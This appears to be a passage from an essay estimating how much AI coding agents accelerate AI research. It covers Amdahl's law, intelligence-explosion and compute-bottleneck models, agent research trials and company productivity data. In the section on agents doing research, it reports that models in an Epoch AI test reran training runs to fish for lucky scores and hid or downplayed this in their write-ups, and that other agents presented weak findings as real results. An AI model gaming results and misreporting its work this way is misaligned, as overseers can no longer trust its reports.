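| Moving towards research that needs smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs before a run and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical agents share | 0.8 to 1 times |

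The top row is the least obvious. A company now splits its GPUs between projects partly because each team spends so long coding that the GPUs would sit idle if one team had them all. If a team could start its next experiment as soon as the last one finished, giving it all the GPUs for a while would make sense.

Together the estimates give a speed-up of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, which they call "just a guess". There is some reason to distrust the method. When they used it for an AI that could do all research work as well as the best human researchers, it gave a speed-up of 417. They thought this implausibly high and instead used 25, which came mainly from surveys.

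Economists have a standard formula for cases like this, in which one input can partly replace another:

speed-up = ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily the sped-up input can replace the others, with higher values meaning easier replacement. At −1 the formula is exactly Amdahl's law. At 0 it becomes *s*^*f*, which has no upper limit. The table keeps *f* at 0.4.

| ρ | Engineering 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited |
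|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 13 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 6.3 | No limit |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's fivefold speed-up lies between the bottom two rows, as we would expect if faster engineering could replace other inputs fairly easily. Amdahl's law could give the same speed-up only if engineering took about 81% of research time. For a tenfold gain in engineering, though, all three rows give speed-ups between 1.6 and 2.5. People who disagree sharply about the long-term future of AI research may therefore agree quite closely about the effect of this year's coding agents.

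### Whether better software could feed on itself

A much larger speed-up would be possible if AI could do all of the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI systems can do every task in AI research, a company can run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Their software improvements would let the company run more or better researchers on the same chips, and those would find further improvements. Forethought calls the result a *software intelligence explosion* because it needs no new hardware.

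But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The outcome depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software quality doubles *r* times.

Suppose automated researchers take a year to double the total research done so far. If *r* is 1.5, the software becomes 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as good, so the company can run the equivalent of 2.8 times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 0.7 years. The one after that takes half a year, and later ones keep getting shorter. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce grows only 1.6-fold, so the second doubling takes about 1.2 years and each later one takes longer. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year.

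To estimate which case applies, Forethought compared how fast research effort grows with how fast AI software improves. For large language models, the compute needed to train a system of given ability has halved roughly every eight months, and the cost of running one has halved every 3.6 months. Forethought gave these figures more weight than older ones from image recognition and game-playing, and settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies an *r* above 1.

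Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reach a similar view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They call the evidence preliminary and say that productivity gains so far are below the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

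Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the same process in stages. A superhuman coder would make AI software research 5 times as fast, an AI equal to the best human researcher 25 times, one vastly better than any researcher 250 times, and a general superintelligence 2,000 times. Without AI help, they thought, people would need about four years to get from the first stage to the second and 19 years to reach the third. With AI help, each step would take about four months. These estimates are very uncertain. For the step to superintelligence, their 80% interval for how long people would need without AI help runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

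Even in this forecast, a superhuman coder is only the first step. An agent that could rebuild any platform might still be poor at choosing experiments, and the feedback loop in Forethought's argument takes full effect only when AI can do both. There may be no single moment when that happens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better AI keeps shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do, but the share never reaches zero. Research could still speed up a great deal, because by Amdahl's law, cutting that share from 10% to 5% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 20 times.

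### The argument that compute is the bottleneck

The main objection is that automated researchers would not have enough compute to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as having two inputs, thinking and research compute. If the two are strong complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, then a huge supply of one helps little without more of the other.

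Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the objection into the formula above, with thinking as the abundant input and compute held fixed. With ρ at −0.2 and the two inputs weighted equally, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold (0.5^(−5) = 32). At that limit, a year of software progress would take about 12 days. If ρ were −1, the limit would be twofold.

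Epoch AI's article on software progress gives a fuller and more recent version of the objection, based on past methods that helped much more in large training runs than in small ones. The article compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In runs of 10^15 calculations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result. In runs 30 times as large, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, and most of the total gain since the LSTM comes from two methods of this kind. The apparently steady stream of new ideas may therefore have been a few old ideas that became more useful as companies built bigger computers. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would miss out on those gains.

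This effect also makes small experiments misleading. Comparing the two designs only in the smaller run would underestimate the Transformer's advantage in the larger run by a factor of four.

Epoch AI calls the argument suggestive and the evidence shaky, which seems right. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure extends the trend by five more powers of ten. Models also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. On the other side, earlier estimates of *r* assumed that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year. Epoch AI's guess is closer to tenfold, which would make *r* higher.

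Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of GPUs can run more and more of them. This argument depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues say that if they do, the limited data suggest software alone couldn't produce an explosion, but it might if researchers can predict large-scale results from small runs. They think only more data can settle this.

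Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that each employee had 30 digital copies working 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour, and said that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland report a survey of five people about the same scenario, in which the estimated speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged about 5.

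OpenAI provided some indirect evidence in August, when new security rules restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra class of models. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, GPU time for those models fell by 59% in a week, but other models used about 85% of the freed time. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as we would expect if GPUs were scarce, although we can't tell from this how valuable those experiments were.

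Time is also a constraint. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that automated research could grow faster than anyone's ability to coordinate it. In the tests of coding teams described earlier, many teams spent several times as much as a single agent to get a slightly better program, which supports this concern.

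### Whether agents can do the research itself

Both the optimistic and the sceptical models depend on how soon AI can choose experiments as well as run them. Several groups tested this in 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a new training method. The researchers picked a recent method that the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the same problem, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's solution achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and in equal time it achieved 15% of that gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

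Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their notes show they knew the repeats would have this effect. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned the repeats in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. A company relying on such agents would have to check every result by hand, which adds to the work that faster engineering can't shorten.

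Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. This suggests that engineering is an obstacle as well as ideas, and that it can be harder in research than in a program with a good set of tests.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central research questions of two unpublished conference papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credits. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They clearly rejected both, with overall scores of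 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, much like those of the human authors. Then they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative findings as real results. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the problems human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had nearly all the same failures.

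Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to account for scores this low, and a larger budget would not have helped, since money was left unspent.

Agents do far better on research when the results can be scored. Anthropic gave a group of agents a safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and a way to measure success. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents improve a small training program without internet access and found large differences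 between models at every stage. The best methods all resembled published ones.

This is close to the pattern in software, where agents succeeded when they had a strict check to work against. Research questions rarely come with such a check, but Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for the next step. Another model, which was given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

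### What AI companies have measured

Second Thoughts quotes Anthropic as saying that the amount of code it merged each day rose tenfold during the five months of the Scion project. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, counting only work they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In 2025, Redwood Research, an outside group, guessed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that a 90% share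 of AI-written code would make engineers less than twice as productive.

OpenAI measures agents' working time instead of lines of code. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used over $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. However, an hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI believes that agents are speeding up its research meaningfully, but says the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

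### From ten times the code to progress

Some of the extra code does little for research because nobody would have written it when coding took more labour. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes benefit customers, but Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so the labour saved overstates their value. They also do nothing directly to make the next model smarter. Some of the other extra code, such as Scion, exists only to cope with the rest.

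If engineering at Anthropic became four times as productive, as its staff estimated, and engineering is 40% of research, Amdahl's law gives a research speed-up of 1.4. The speed-up is 1.7 if the added engineering replaces other inputs as easily as in the bottom row of the earlier table. But Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, which faster coding doesn't change in the short run. AI progress as a whole would therefore be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

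METR's November estimate, that the pace at Anthropic had about doubled, was higher. If the doubling refers to research and came entirely from AI, it exceeds the speedup Amdahl's law allows when agents do only 40% of the work, even if they do it instantly. In that case, either engineering is more than 40% of research, or researchers have found ways to use abundant code in place of scarcer resources, or agents now help with the rest of the work too.

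There is evidence for the last of these. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% took no time at all and the rest went at the old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If the remaining 74% also went one and a half times as fast, the speed-up would be about 2, matching METR's estimate. This calculation counts only people's time, so extra waiting for GPUs would lower the speed-up.

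Outsiders can't yet tell which explanation is right, because only the companies have the necessary figures. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular reports on how much research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving. They say that to estimate *r* properly, researchers also need to know how companies divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.
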